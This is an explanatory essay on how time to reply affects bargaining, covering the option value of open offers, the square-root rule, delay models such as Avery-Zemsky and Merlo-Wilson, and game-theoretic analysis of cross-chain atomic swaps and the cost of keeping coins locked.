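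*Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (Kuno, 2026) estimates that buyers on Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, benefit from the right to search elsewhere during a negotiation, partly because sellers would raise their list prices if buyers lost that right.

### Options that arrive later

Often a party has no alternative yet but may find one if the talks go on. Chang (2016), in *Delay in Bargaining with Outside Options*, studies a buyer whose outside option arrives at a random time. The seller sees neither its arrival nor its value, and does not know how much he values her good. She can profit by making some buyers wait.

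Suppose a licence costs the seller nothing to supply. One type of buyer values it at £20 and can gain £8 elsewhere, while another values it at £10 and can gain £3 elsewhere. For simplicity, both have their outside options from the start, and the seller can commit to her prices. She charges £12 today, or £4 at a later date, when a gain is worth half as much as it is today. The low-value buyer waits, because his later gain of £6 is worth £3 today, as much as his outside option. The high-value buyer would gain £16 by waiting, which is worth £8 today. He gets the same £8 by paying £12 now, so he has no reason to wait. The seller earns £12 from the high-value buyer and the equivalent of £2 today from the low-value buyer.

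If both types could gain only £3 elsewhere, the high-value buyer would be willing to pay up to £17, but he would now prefer to wait for the cheap later offer unless the seller lowered her price to £12. If most buyers are of the high-value type, she does better to charge £17 and sell nothing to the rest.

The buyer's right to withdraw makes delay useful here. Without it, the seller could do just as well with a lottery in which a low-value buyer either gets the licence today or gets nothing. A buyer who can withdraw takes his outside option if he loses the lottery, but he has to postpone that option to get the delayed offer.

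A seller who cannot commit to her prices earns more if the option arrives late than if it is there from the start, in which case there is no delay. If it arrives at random, she can earn almost as much as if she could commit, even when it usually arrives very soon. Chang sees this as a reason for firms to launch a product before their rivals do.

In Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2007), *Bargaining with Arrival of New Traders*, a seller bargains with one buyer while a second may arrive. If the second buyer arrives, the seller holds an auction. Until then, she lowers her price gradually, and agreement can take a long time even if she can change her price as often as she likes.

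If the seller could sell quickly only at a very low price, she would rather wait for the second buyer. If she simply waited, the first buyer would agree to pay more, and she would want to sell to him at once. In equilibrium she does something in between, lowering her price a little further after each refusal. A refusal suggests that the first buyer's value is low, so he would also bid less in the auction, which makes waiting for it less attractive to her.

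Most of this depends on the auction. If the second buyer would pay a fixed £100,000 whatever the first buyer's value, the seller would learn nothing about her alternative from a refusal, and the argument for delay would fail. Even with the auction, she gains nothing from being able to bargain before the second buyer arrives. Because she cannot commit to a price, her expected payoff falls to what she would get by ignoring the first buyer until then. When new traders arrive often, the chance that a rival buyer or seller will appear affects the division of the surplus more than the players' patience does.

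## Time to reply when values change

A party may also wait because the asset's value could change. In the opening example, the buyer had a week to answer, but he also valued the asset more than the seller did. To see what the time alone is worth, suppose the asset is worth 100 to both today and is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80 to both tomorrow. The seller offers it at 100, and the buyer has until tomorrow to answer.

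If the value rises to 120, the buyer accepts and gains 20. If it falls to 80, he refuses and loses nothing, so the offer is worth 10 to him on average. Half of the time, the seller sells an asset worth 120 for 100. Otherwise she keeps an asset worth 80, as she would have without the offer. The offer therefore costs her 10 on average, and the buyer's gain comes entirely from her.

If she asks 110 instead, he gains only 10 when the value rises, and her gift to him shrinks to 5. He still won't buy if the value falls. To be sure of selling, she would have to ask no more than 80, and the gift would grow to 20. Since the trade itself creates no gain here, she would do best to make no offer.

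Now suppose the asset is worth 30 more to the buyer than to the seller. If he had to answer at once, she could ask 130. If he can wait until tomorrow, when the asset will be worth either 150 or 110 to him, she can ask 110 and be sure of selling, or ask 150 and sell only if the value rises. Asking 150 leaves her with either 150 in cash or an asset worth 80, an average of 115, so she chooses the higher price. If the asset were worth 50 more to him, she would ask 130, which he would always accept, because the higher price would bring her an average of only 125. In general, she risks a refusal when the gain from trade is less than 40, the gap between the two possible values.

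The buyer has an option only while the seller is bound by her offer. In the model of *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, traders can bind themselves to an offer until the other side makes a counteroffer.

### The square-root rule

A real price can move by any amount, and small moves are more likely than large ones. *Volatility*, written σ, is the standard deviation of the price change over a year, as a fraction of the price. If the changes on different days are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. For an asset with price S, the price change over T years has a standard deviation of s = Sσ√T.

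Suppose the change x follows a normal distribution with an average of zero, and the seller has offered the asset at today's price. Traders call such an option "at the money". The buyer gains x if it is positive and nothing otherwise, so his average gain is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4 Sσ√T.

The French mathematician Louis Bachelier found this formula around 1900 while studying options on government bonds in Paris, as Schachermayer and Teichmann explain in *How Close Are the Option Pricing Formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?* The same rule follows approximately from the Black–Scholes formula, the standard modern method of pricing options, which assumes that prices change by random percentages. *Estimating ATM Option Prices* (Gundersen, 2023) derives the rule this way and tests it on Apple shares. With the share at about $174.50, a volatility of 20 per cent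 and a week to expiry, the rule gives $1.95. A nearly identical option last traded at $1.86.

For an asset that trades every day of the year and has a volatility of 60 per cent, a 24-hour window is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × √(1/365), or about 1.3 per cent of its price. A seller who gives a buyer a day to think about an asset worth £100,000 gives away about £1,250. Four days are worth twice as much as one, and one hour is worth about 0.26 per cent. The first hour adds about ten times as much as the twenty-fourth, so cutting the window from 24 hours to 23 saves the seller very little.

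The buyer can answer at any time, but if waiting costs him nothing, he should wait until the deadline. If he accepts early, he loses the chance to refuse if the asset's value later falls. He may have good reason to answer sooner if he would earn something from owning the asset, or if he has to keep money set aside while he waits.

The rule could fail in several ways, but a long window makes little difference. Schachermayer and Teichmann show that Bachelier's value exceeds the Black–Scholes value by at most Sσ³T^(3/2)/(12√(2π)). At 60 per cent volatility, this bound is about 0.0001 per cent of the price for a one-day window and 0.7 per cent for a full year, when the option itself is worth about 24 per cent.

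The pattern of price changes matters more. In the example with values of 120 and 80, the standard deviation is 20, so the rule gives 8 when the correct answer is 10. When news is rare but moves the price a lot, the rule's answer is too high, and the error is larger. Suppose the price has a 98 per cent chance of not moving on a given day and otherwise jumps up or down by 22 per cent. Its standard deviation is about the same as in the one-day example above, but the window is worth only 0.22 per cent. On the day of a court ruling that decides what the asset is worth, however, a few hours can be worth far more than an estimate based on annual volatility.

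The rule also assumes that the buyer would gain nothing by accepting now. More precisely, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *A Simple Approach to Option Valuation and Hedging in the Black-Scholes Model*, require the strike price to equal the forward price, meaning the price agreed today for delivery on the expiry date. Over a day or two, interest is so small that today's price will do. If the seller asks m more than that, Bachelier's approximation for the value of her offer is

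C(m) ≈ a − m/2 + m²/(4πa),

where a is the value at the money. With a price of 100 and a = 1.25, a markup of 1 reduces the value of the offer to 0.81, and a markup of 2 reduces it to 0.50. The markup also makes a sale less likely.

The formula also works for negative m. If the buyer would gain 2 by accepting at once, the offer is worth about 2.50 to him, so being able to wait adds only 0.50. The square-root rule therefore gives the most that waiting can add under its assumptions. A buyer who is keen to buy gains less from having time to reply, because the news is less likely to change his mind.

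### Why patient players make low offers

*Option Values and Bargaining Delays* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) studies a version of Rubinstein's game in which both players know the asset's value, but that value may change. A player can wait for news before answering, so each offer includes an option. Sellers who understand this will adjust their prices, and so will buyers whose bids stay open. Patient players minimise the option's value by making conservative offers, which the other player rejects if the asset's value increases.

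An offer of money for an asset fails after the asset's value rises for the same reason that the seller's asking price failed after a fall. The following game, which is simpler than Avery and Zemsky's, shows why patience matters. Two heirs own a painting worth 100, and neither gets anything from it until they agree who will keep it. One heir offers to keep the painting and pay his sister a fixed sum. The painting's value then rises or falls by a fifth, with equal probability, and she answers. If she refuses, she makes the next proposal one period later, and the value again moves by a fifth before he answers.

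Let p be the proposer's expected payoff as a fraction of the painting's current value, and δ the discount factor of both heirs. If she refuses, she becomes the proposer, which is worth δp times the new value to her today. He can pay her just enough to make her accept after a fall, 0.8δp. After a rise she refuses, and he has to answer her proposal in the next period. A player who answers gets δp on average, so

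p = ½ × 0.8(1 − δp) + ½ × 1.2δ²p.

With δ = 0.95, p is 0.477. He offers her 36.3. If the value falls, she accepts and he keeps 43.7. If it rises, she refuses, because proposing next time is worth 54.4 to her today. His own prospects are then worth 51.7. On average he gets 47.7. He could have offered her 54.4 and been sure she would accept, but he would have kept only 45.6 on average.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, both heirs lose much more from a refusal. He offers 49, she accepts regardless of what happens to the value, and he keeps 51 on average. Low offers by both heirs form an equilibrium only if δ is above about 0.94. Patience has the same effect as the small gain from trade in the earlier example, because each heir loses little when the other refuses.

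With patient heirs, half of all offers fail, and the resulting delays destroy about 7 per cent of the painting's value. This happens even though both heirs always know what the painting is worth and neither expects its value to rise. The offers fail because they are for a fixed sum. If the brother instead offered his sister a share of whatever the painting turned out to be worth, she would still benefit from a rise after accepting, so she would have no reason to refuse.

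Avery and Zemsky also find equilibria in which the players wait many periods before anyone makes a serious offer. Their game has several equilibrium outcomes, which can be used to support a wait. For instance, if a player makes a serious offer too soon, both can switch to an outcome that is bad for that player. In a limiting case, the wait can become arbitrarily long and the payoffs arbitrarily small. I expect occasional refused offers to be much more common in practice than these long waits, which require both players to expect the same response to an early offer.

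Some laboratory evidence suggests that people hold back when they expect news. In *Waiting for the Right Offer*, Ding and Lehrer ran experiments in which a seller knew the quality of a good and the buyer learned about it gradually. Buyers who expected more signals hesitated, and they raised their offers substantially only after enough good news. The news made them less likely to lose money on low-quality goods, but it did not make trade more efficient. The experiments implement a model from Daley and Green's *Bargaining and news*, in which the buyer makes all the offers and, in theory, gains nothing from being able to negotiate a better price. They do not test Avery and Zemsky's account of low offers, because the buyers were not answering a standing offer.

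### Delay that benefits both sides

Delay is a waste in the heirs' game, but in other cases both parties prefer to wait because the surplus is likely to grow. Merlo and Wilson (1995), in *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, let both the size of the surplus and the order of moves change at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation. Merlo and Tang (2011), in *Identification and Estimation of Stochastic Bargaining Models*, set out the version that economists usually apply to data. In each period the players see the size of the surplus, one of them makes an offer or passes, and the others answer before the surplus changes again, so nobody can hold an offer while waiting for news.

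Let c be the current surplus, w the total that the players can expect from the game, and w′ that total in the next period. Then

w = max(c, δE[w′]),

where E[w′] is the average of w′ given what they know now. They agree if c is at least as large as δE[w′], and otherwise they wait.

Suppose the surplus in a house sale is £20,000 today and will be either £30,000 or £14,000 next month, with equal chances, and will then stay the same. Each month a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller proposes, and the monthly discount factor is 0.95. Next month's surplus is £22,000 on average, which is worth £20,900 today, or £10,450 to each of them. If the seller proposes today, she must offer the buyer £10,450, which leaves her only £9,550. She would rather wait, and so would the buyer if he were proposing. If today's surplus were £22,000, with the same prospects, whoever proposed would make an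 acceptable offer and keep £11,550.

Who proposes affects how the players divide the surplus but not when they agree. Merlo and Tang call this the "separation principle". The players agree on the date that a single owner would choose to maximise the expected discounted surplus. In *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining*, Merlo and Wilson (1997) prove that the outcome is efficient when the players share a discount factor and can divide the surplus however they like. Economists have used the model to study coalition governments, corporate bankruptcies and the renegotiation of sovereign debt.

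In *Sequential Bargaining in a Stochastic Environment*, Breccia (2006) applies the idea to a firm and a union that must agree on a fixed wage before the firm can invest in a project. They agree once the project's fluctuating cash flow reaches a threshold. If both discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and the cash flow has a volatility of 20 per cent and no trend, the standard formula for such thresholds implies that they wait until the project is worth nearly 1.9 times its cost. If they agreed as soon as the project covered its cost, they would have almost nothing to share.

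Efficiency is less certain when a party has an outside option. Ning (2019), in *Essays on Stochastic Bargaining and Label Informativeness*, studies two firms that may collaborate on a project whose value changes at random. Without outside options, they wait for the efficient length of time. If a firm has an outside option good enough to matter, the weaker firm bears part of the cost of waiting but expects the other to take much of the benefit, so the firms agree or leave too early. More frequent counteroffers reduce the problem by balancing the firms' bargaining power, and can make even the proposer better off. *Bargaining with stochastic disagreement payoffs* (2002) shows that delay can also be inefficient when the players' payoffs during disagreement vary at random and the proposer can postpone an offer without losing the turn.

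Under Merlo and Wilson's rules, the heirs would agree at once. The painting's expected value in the next period is 100, which is worth only 95 to them today, so they gain nothing by waiting. They fail to agree in the earlier game only because the painting's value changes between the offer and the answer.

### A slow counteroffer and a long window

When the surplus was fixed, a buyer who needed three days to make a counteroffer, while the seller needed one, got only a quarter of the surplus. When values change, having three days to accept an offer on an asset with 60 per cent volatility is worth up to 2.2 per cent of the price to the buyer. The three days hurt him in the first case because he has already refused the seller's offer and has no choice to make until he can make his own. They help him in the second because he can still accept her offer at the end.

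Time to reply can both hurt and help a buyer. Suppose his board needs three days to approve a counteroffer, and the seller has committed to keeping her offer open during that time. The slow counteroffer weakens his threat to refuse, while the open offer gives him an option. Which effect matters more depends on how costly delay is and how much the value could change.

The option may still not make the buyer better off, because the seller knows about it when she sets her price. The heirs' game shows how large this effect can be. The table compares the expected payoffs from a painting worth 100 when the responder must answer before its value changes with those when the responder can answer afterwards. The same rule applies to both heirs in every round.

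| Discount factor | Time of answer | Proposer | Responder | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | before the change | 55.6 | 44.4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | after the change | 51.0 | 49.0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | before the change | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0 |
| 0.95 | after the change | 47.7 | 45.3 | 7.0 |

Impatient heirs want to avoid a refusal, so the proposer offers more to make up for the responder's right to wait for news, and the responder gains 4.6. If the heirs are patient, the proposer makes a low offer instead, and the right to wait leaves the responder 3.4 worse off. Both patient heirs would prefer a rule that required an immediate answer.

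This comparison assumes that the proposer knows about the window before making an offer. If the seller names a price for an immediate answer and then gives the buyer another day, she can no longer raise the price to make up for it, and the buyer keeps the full value of the extra time.

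## How one party's delay shortens the other's choice: the cross-chain swap

Under a fixed expiry, one party's delay leaves the other less time to choose, which was not the case in the heirs' game. Swaps between owners of different cryptocurrencies are a good case for studying this because computer programs enforce the deadlines and either party can withdraw partway through.

Suppose Alice has bitcoins, Bob has litecoins, and they want to swap. A *blockchain* is a public record of who owns which coins, kept jointly by many computers. Bitcoin and Litecoin have separate blockchains, and a program on one cannot check what happens on the other. Nobody can reverse a payment on either. If Alice pays first, Bob may keep her coins and send nothing. They could send their coins through an exchange, but then they would have to trust it. An *atomic swap* lets them trade without a middleman. As long as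 both parties act in time, either each gets the other's coins or each gets its own back.

### The hash time lock contract

The usual tool for this is a *hash time lock contract*, a small program that holds one party's coins on a blockchain. It pays the coins to the other party if that party enters a secret before a deadline. After the deadline, the original owner can take the coins back. The program checks the secret against its *hash*, a number that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse.

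Bitcoin Wiki's *Atomic swap* credits its description of the procedure to a forum user called TierNolan. In its usual form, it has four steps:

1. Alice makes up a secret and computes its hash. She locks her bitcoins in a contract that will pay Bob if he enters the secret within 48 hours. He can see the hash but not the secret.
2. Bob locks his litecoins in a contract with the same hash, which will pay Alice if she enters the secret within 24 hours.
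3. Alice enters the secret and collects the litecoins. This makes the secret public.
4. Bob copies the secret and collects the bitcoins.

Alice's contract has to expire later than Bob's. If both expired at the same moment, she could reveal the secret at the last minute, collect his coins and take back her own before he had time to use it.

Refunds come only when the contracts expire, even if it is clear much earlier that the swap will fail. If Bob never locks his coins, Alice still has to wait 48 hours for hers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (Dubovitskaya, Ackerer and Xu, 2021) points out that Bob's freedom not to lock can tie up Alice's funds for nothing.

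### A call option without a premium

Once Bob has locked his coins, Alice can watch prices before deciding whether to reveal the secret. Han, Lin and Yu's *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* (2019) shows that this gives her an American call option for which she pays no premium. The strike price is the agreed number of her coins, the option expires at the deadline of Bob's contract, and she exercises it by revealing the secret. ZmnSCPxj had made the same comparison in a 2018 mailing-list post, *HTLCs as American Call Option*.

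Han and colleagues estimated the option's value from a year of daily prices up to May 2019, for eight currency pairs that include bitcoin. They first averaged Alice's gain on days when Bob's coins rose and the loss she could avoid on days when they fell. Each came to about 1 per cent of the value of the swap, compared with about 0.3 per cent for stock indices and 0.15 per cent for ordinary currencies in the same setting. They added the gain and the avoided loss to measure how unfair the swap is, but this counts the same right twice, because the gain measures the option against not trading at all and the avoided loss measures it against a swap that Alice could not leave.

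Their second estimate uses the Cox–Ross–Rubinstein model, a standard way of pricing American options. It builds a tree of possible prices, in which the price moves up or down at each step, and works back from the expiry date to today. In their results section, they estimate that the premium for a one-day option on the cryptocurrency pairs should be between about 1 and 2.3 per cent of the asset's value, although their abstract gives 2 to 3 per cent. For stocks and ordinary currencies, they estimate about 0.3 per cent. The square-root rule gave 1.3 per cent for a day at 60 per cent volatility, so these estimates are plausible.

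Han and colleagues conclude that the swap is unfair to Bob because he gives Alice an option for nothing. Whether it is unfair depends on the exchange rate. If Bob knows that Alice will be able to wait, he can ask for more of her coins, just as a seller who leaves an offer open can raise her price. The contract has no separate premium, but the rate may include one. A higher rate also makes Alice more likely to withdraw.

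Alice's position resembles a call option only once Bob has locked his coins. Until then, her locked coins are an offer to Bob that she cannot withdraw before her contract expires. Bob can also watch prices before deciding whether to lock his coins or back out. But locking only gives Alice the choice of completing the swap, so Bob's right to continue has value only if she may still want to trade.

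### Solving the swap backward

Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs*, model both decisions. They measure all values in Alice's coins. One of Bob's coins is worth 2 of hers at the start, and its price moves at random, with hourly volatility of 10 per cent and an upward trend of 0.2 per cent an hour. If the swap succeeds, each party values the coins it receives at 30 per cent above their market price. This *success premium*, which is unrelated to an option premium, reflects both the party's preference for the other currency and its wish to be known as reliable. Both parties know all these values and discount future payoffs at 1 per cent an hour.

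A transaction takes 3 hours to become final on Alice's blockchain and 4 hours on Bob's. Bob can read the secret an hour after Alice sends it, before her transaction is final. If neither waits longer than necessary, Alice locks her coins at hour 0, Bob locks his at hour 3, and Alice reveals the secret at hour 7. Bob uses it at hour 8, and both have their new coins at hour 11. The price therefore has 3 hours to move before Bob decides and another 4 before Alice does.

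Backward induction starts with Bob's last move. Once Alice has revealed the secret, Bob has lost his own coin and can only collect hers or get nothing, so he is certain to collect.

At hour 7, Alice can continue and receive Bob's coin 4 hours later, or stop and have her own coins back 7 hours later. Let K be the agreed number of her coins for one of his, and P the current price of his coin. Let α be her success premium, r her discount rate and μ the price trend. The confirmation times are τ₁ on her blockchain and τ₂ on his, and ε is the time Bob needs to see the secret. She is indifferent between continuing and stopping if

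(1 + α) P e^((μ − r)τ₂) = K e^(−r(ε + 2τ₁)).

Solving for P gives her cut-off price,

P = K e^((r − μ)τ₂ − r(ε + 2τ₁)) / (1 + α).

With K = 2, this is 2 × e^(0.032 − 0.070) / 1.3, or about 1.48. Alice continues if the price is above 1.48 and stops otherwise. Because of the success premium, she stays in the swap unless the price has fallen by about 26 per cent or more.

At hour 3, Bob continues only if the price lies within a band. If it is too high, he would rather keep his coin, and if it is too low, he would like to sell but expects Alice to stop. Xu and colleagues show the band only in graphs, but their equations give limits of about 1.18 and 2.39 for K = 2. When the price is 1.18, it has only about a 12 per cent chance of recovering enough for Alice to continue. If it does not, Bob will be unable to access his coin for 12 hours.

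At hour 0, Alice decides whether to start the swap. She pays too much if the rate is too high, and Bob will probably not lock if it is too low. Xu and colleagues find that she starts only if the rate is between 1.5 and 2.5.

Even then, the swap often fails. The table shows what their equations imply for a swap that Alice has started, rounded to whole percentages.

| Agreed rate | Bob withdraws | Alice withdraws | Swap succeeds |
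|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 58% | 3% | 39% |
| 1.8 | 32% | 7% | 61% |
| 2.0 | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| 2.2 | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| 2.4 | 4% | 33% | 62% |

The swap is most likely to succeed, with a chance of about 72 per cent, when the exchange rate is slightly above the starting price. When the rate equals the starting price, Bob withdraws about as often as Alice. Earlier work had treated the swap as an option for Alice alone, but a premium paid only by her would do nothing to keep Bob in the swap. The *4-Swap* protocol (2025) puts premiums on both blockchains.

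The exact percentages are a poor guide to real swaps. A volatility of 10 per cent an hour is about 16 times that of an asset with an annual volatility of 60 per cent. With the lower volatility and a rate of 2, hardly any swap in the model would fail. But a success premium of 30 per cent is also very large. If Alice gained only 2 per cent from completing the swap, then even with the lower volatility, and ignoring discounting and the trend, there would be about a one in eight chance that the price fell far enough in 7 hours to make her withdraw.

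Members of the community of the trading platform Bisq told Xu and colleagues that 3 to 5 per cent of its trades fail and go to arbitration, and that the share rises when markets are volatile. This fits the model, although Bisq's users pay deposits, which discourage withdrawal, and trades can fail for other reasons.

In the model, swaps fail less often if the parties care more about completing them, if volatility is lower or if transactions become final sooner. They also fail less often if Bob can choose how many coins to lock after seeing the price. A fixed rate, like the fixed sums in the heirs' game, may no longer suit both parties after the price has moved.

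### Giving the parties time to wait

In practice, the parties allow themselves far more time than their transactions need. Xu and colleagues argue that this sets off a chain of delays. More time before the deadline makes Alice's option to reveal the secret or withhold it more valuable, which lowers Bob's expected payoff. Bob therefore locks as late as possible, so that he sees more of the price movement and she sees less. Alice anticipates this and starts as late as possible, to limit his choice and extend her own. Bob anticipates that too, so he agrees to give her only the shortest possible time to start.

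They make this argument in words, as one reason for leaving waiting out of the model. Their numerical results don't test it, because they solve only the case of zero waiting time, in which a party that doesn't move at once can no longer complete the swap before the contracts expire.

Suppose Bob's coins are initially worth 100 to him and always worth 6 more to Alice, who has agreed to pay 103 for them. Their value changes twice before the deadline, each time rising or falling by 4 with equal probability. Assume that moves are recorded instantly and that neither party loses anything by waiting.

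| Bob decides | Alice decides | Bob's average gain | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | at the start | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| at the start | at the deadline | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| after one change | at the deadline | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| at the deadline | at the deadline | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If Bob locks his coins at the start and Alice waits, she reveals the secret unless the value has fallen twice. She then gains 4.25 on average. Bob gains almost nothing, because a quarter of the time he has to give up coins worth 108 in exchange for 103.

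If Bob also waits until the deadline, he refuses when his coins are worth 108 to him, and Alice refuses when they are worth 92 to him. They trade only if the value is back at 100, which happens half the time. Bob's gain rises from 0.25 to 1.50, while Alice's falls from 4.25 to 1.50 because his delay leaves her no time to wait for news after he commits.

Bob's reason to wait does not depend on these numbers. If he locks early, the trade goes ahead whenever it suits Alice at the deadline, but if he waits until then, it must also suit him. Waiting can't leave him worse off as long as the delay itself does him no harm and his lock takes effect immediately.

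Locking coins takes time in practice, so Bob has to stop delaying a little earlier. Han and colleagues explain that if Alice reveals the secret after Bob's contract has expired, he can take back his own coins and then use the secret to collect hers. If he leaves her too little time to collect safely, she will let the swap lapse.

Short delays by Bob do little to limit Alice's choice. If her deadline is 24 hours after the start, then under the square-root rule Bob has to delay for 18 hours to halve the value of her option.

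### Does Alice start late?

The next step in the argument is weaker, because if Bob is going to wait until the deadline anyway, it makes no difference in the example when Alice locks her coins. Whether she locks them at the beginning or at the last moment, the trade takes place only if the final value suits them both. Her delay doesn't reduce Bob's choice, because he would not have decided earlier.

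If Alice expected Bob to lock promptly, she would want to start early, because this would give her more time to watch prices before revealing the secret. She must therefore have other reasons for starting late. Waiting lets her keep using her coins and avoid starting a swap that already looks likely to fail. Both reasons concern the cost of locking up coins, whereas Xu and colleagues explain her delay by the value of having a choice.

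The conclusion that the parties will agree on a short timetable still holds in the example, for a simpler reason. Each gains 3.00 if both act at once but only 1.50 if both can wait, because half of the trades then fail even though Alice always values the coins more than Bob does. Alice would prefer a long timetable only if she could count on Bob to lock at the start. He would use the extra time himself, so she wants a short timetable as much as he does.

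### Moving prices and fixed deadlines

The chain also depends on prices moving far enough to change someone's decision. If the value in the example changed by 1 each time instead of 4, both parties would want to trade at 103 whatever happened.

Belotti, Moretti and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, prove that following TierNolan's procedure is the only subgame perfect equilibrium if each party always prefers the assets it will receive to those it gives up. Under this condition, the procedure itself gives nobody a reason to withdraw. A swap between two currencies with stable prices, or one that both parties badly need, comes close to meeting the condition.

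Bob's delay shortens Alice's window only if her deadline stays fixed. Xu and colleagues assume that the parties agree on both expiry times before they start. Han and colleagues count both from when Alice starts, with Bob's contract expiring after 24 hours and Alice's after 48. If Bob takes 10 hours to lock, Alice has 14 hours left before his contract expires. But if Alice starts late under this rule, both deadlines move later and Bob loses no time.

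In the swap tools published by Decred, a cryptocurrency project, Bob's contract instead expires 24 hours after he runs the command that creates it, so Alice has a full day to decide however long he takes to lock his coins. In Decred's worked example, Bob locks about 15 minutes after Alice, and his contract expires about 15 minutes later than it would have if he had locked immediately.

Waiting still lets Bob see more of the price movement, but it now makes the swap less safe for him. His contract normally expires 24 hours before Alice's, which gives him a day to use the secret even if she reveals it at the last moment. If he waits 20 hours before locking, he may have only 4 hours. If he waits more than 24, his contract expires after hers, and she could take back her own coins and then collect his. The first link in the chain therefore fails with these tools, because Bob's delay shortens his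 own time instead of Alice's.

Swaps use both kinds of clock. bcoin's *Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* uses a relative time lock, which lets the owner reclaim the coins only after a set period. eigenwallet, a tool for swapping bitcoins for the currency Monero, cancels a swap if the other party has not collected the bitcoins within about 12 hours of the start. All the earlier moves have to fit within those 12 hours, so time spent on one leaves less for the others.

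Bob may not need to delay to limit Alice's choice, because he creates the second contract and could lock his coins immediately with an expiry of 2 hours instead of 24. Alice would notice, since Decred tells her to check the expiry time before she collects. But her coins are already locked, and if the swap still suits her, she does better to reveal the secret within 2 hours than to wait for a refund. The short expiry gives her less time to watch prices and doesn't use up Bob's safety margin. His only reason to delay as well would be to see more of the price movement before he commits.

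## The cost of keeping assets locked

While a contract holds Alice's and Bob's coins, neither can spend, lend or sell them. Xu and colleagues argue that both therefore prefer early deadlines, because they get each other's coins sooner if the swap succeeds and their own back sooner if it fails. Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, expect that when prices are volatile, the parties may instead run the swap as slowly as possible to keep the option of withdrawing. Which effect is stronger depends on how much prices move and how much the parties lose by waiting.

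### How long it pays to wait

A rough comparison is possible with the square-root rule, though neither pair of effects has been put together this way in the two papers. Suppose a party can complete a trade now or decide after a time T, and completing it now would bring no gain. Being able to wait is worth about 0.4σ√T, as a fraction of the amount at stake. If the party loses a fraction r of that amount for each unit of time, waiting costs about rT. The net gain is

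0.4σ√T − rT.

The value of waiting grows quickly at first and then more slowly, while the cost grows at a constant rate. The net gain is largest when

√T = 0.2σ/r.

At that point, the cost equals half the value of the option. If the party waits four times as long, the cost equals the option's whole value.

Xu and colleagues use an hourly volatility of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent an hour. The net gain from waiting peaks after 4 hours, when the option is worth 8 per cent and waiting has cost 4 per cent, and falls to zero after 16 hours. With these values, locked assets give a party a strong reason to hurry.

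But the values are extreme. An hourly volatility of 10 per cent is equivalent to an annual volatility of about 936 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent an hour, £100 received in a week is worth only £19 today. The table compares these values with more ordinary ones.

| Volatility a year | Cost of waiting a year | Net gain peaks after | Value of one day | Cost of one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
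| 936% | 8,760% | 4 hours | 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 229% | 1 day | 1.3% | 0.63% |
| 60% | 50% | 21 days | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.8 years | 1.3% | 0.014% |

The square-root rule is less accurate over several years, so the last peak is only a rough figure. For a wait of a day or two, this hardly matters. At 5 per cent a year, the first day of waiting is worth about 90 times what it costs. A party would stop after one day only if the cost were about 229 per cent a year.

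Volatility can also exceed 60 per cent. EconoTimes' *Deribit Christmas Bitcoin Options Show a 32-Point Downside Volatility Premium* (2026) reports 86 and 118 per cent for bitcoin, based on an unverified snapshot of option prices in early December 2026. Both figures are still far below 936 per cent, and higher volatility makes waiting more attractive.

Lock-up cost matters more when prices barely move. Suppose Alice and Bob swap two *stablecoins*, currencies designed to stay worth one dollar each, and the exchange rate between them has a volatility of 1 per cent a year. If lock-up costs 5 per cent a year, the net gain peaks after 14 hours. The option is then worth less than 0.02 per cent, so neither party has much reason to wait.

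### What the coins could have earned

A reasonable estimate of r is the income an owner gives up by locking coins in a swap. Owners of some currencies can earn rewards by *staking*, or committing coins to help run the blockchain. In the third quarter of 2026, staking ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, paid 2.63 per cent a year before costs, according to figures from the asset manager Bitwise in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). CF Benchmarks' *CF ETH Staking Reward Rate Index*, which deducts the fees of staking services, stood at 2.74 per cent on 11 May.

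Yields on other blockchains can be higher. The Block's *Ethereum, Solana and Avalanche get busier and cheaper* reports second-quarter yields of 6.25 per cent for Solana and 2.84 per cent for Ethereum. More than 90 per cent of the rewards on both were newly issued coins, which dilute the value of existing ones and so make the yield less impressive as a return on investment. This doesn't reduce the lock-up cost, however, because an owner whose coins are in a swap contract suffers the same dilution and gets none of the new coins.

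Lending the stablecoin USDC on the Fluid market paid an average of 7.32 per cent over 30 days in late 2026 (EconoTimes, *Fluid’s USD Coin (USDC) Yield Averaged 7.32% Over 30 Days*, 2026). At the start of December, another market paid 2.75 per cent on USDC and 1.54 per cent on its rival USDT (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Lending Market Shows $1.6 Billion Gap Between Supplied Assets and Borrowing*, 2026). By comparison, ten-year US government bonds paid 4.8 per cent (Daodu, *Ethereum Staking Pays About 3% and a 10-Year Treasury Pays 4.8%*, 2026).

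At these rates, £100,000 of coins earns between £4 and £20 a day. A day to decide is worth about £1,250 under the square-root rule. Staked coins often take time to release, so a one-day swap may cost several days' income, but staking £100,000 of ether for ten days earns only about £72.

A professional dealer can lose more. If she turns over her stock once a day at a profit of 0.14 per cent, coins she can't use cost her about 50 per cent of their value a year. In this case, the third in the table, she would still gain from waiting up to three weeks if nothing else stopped her.

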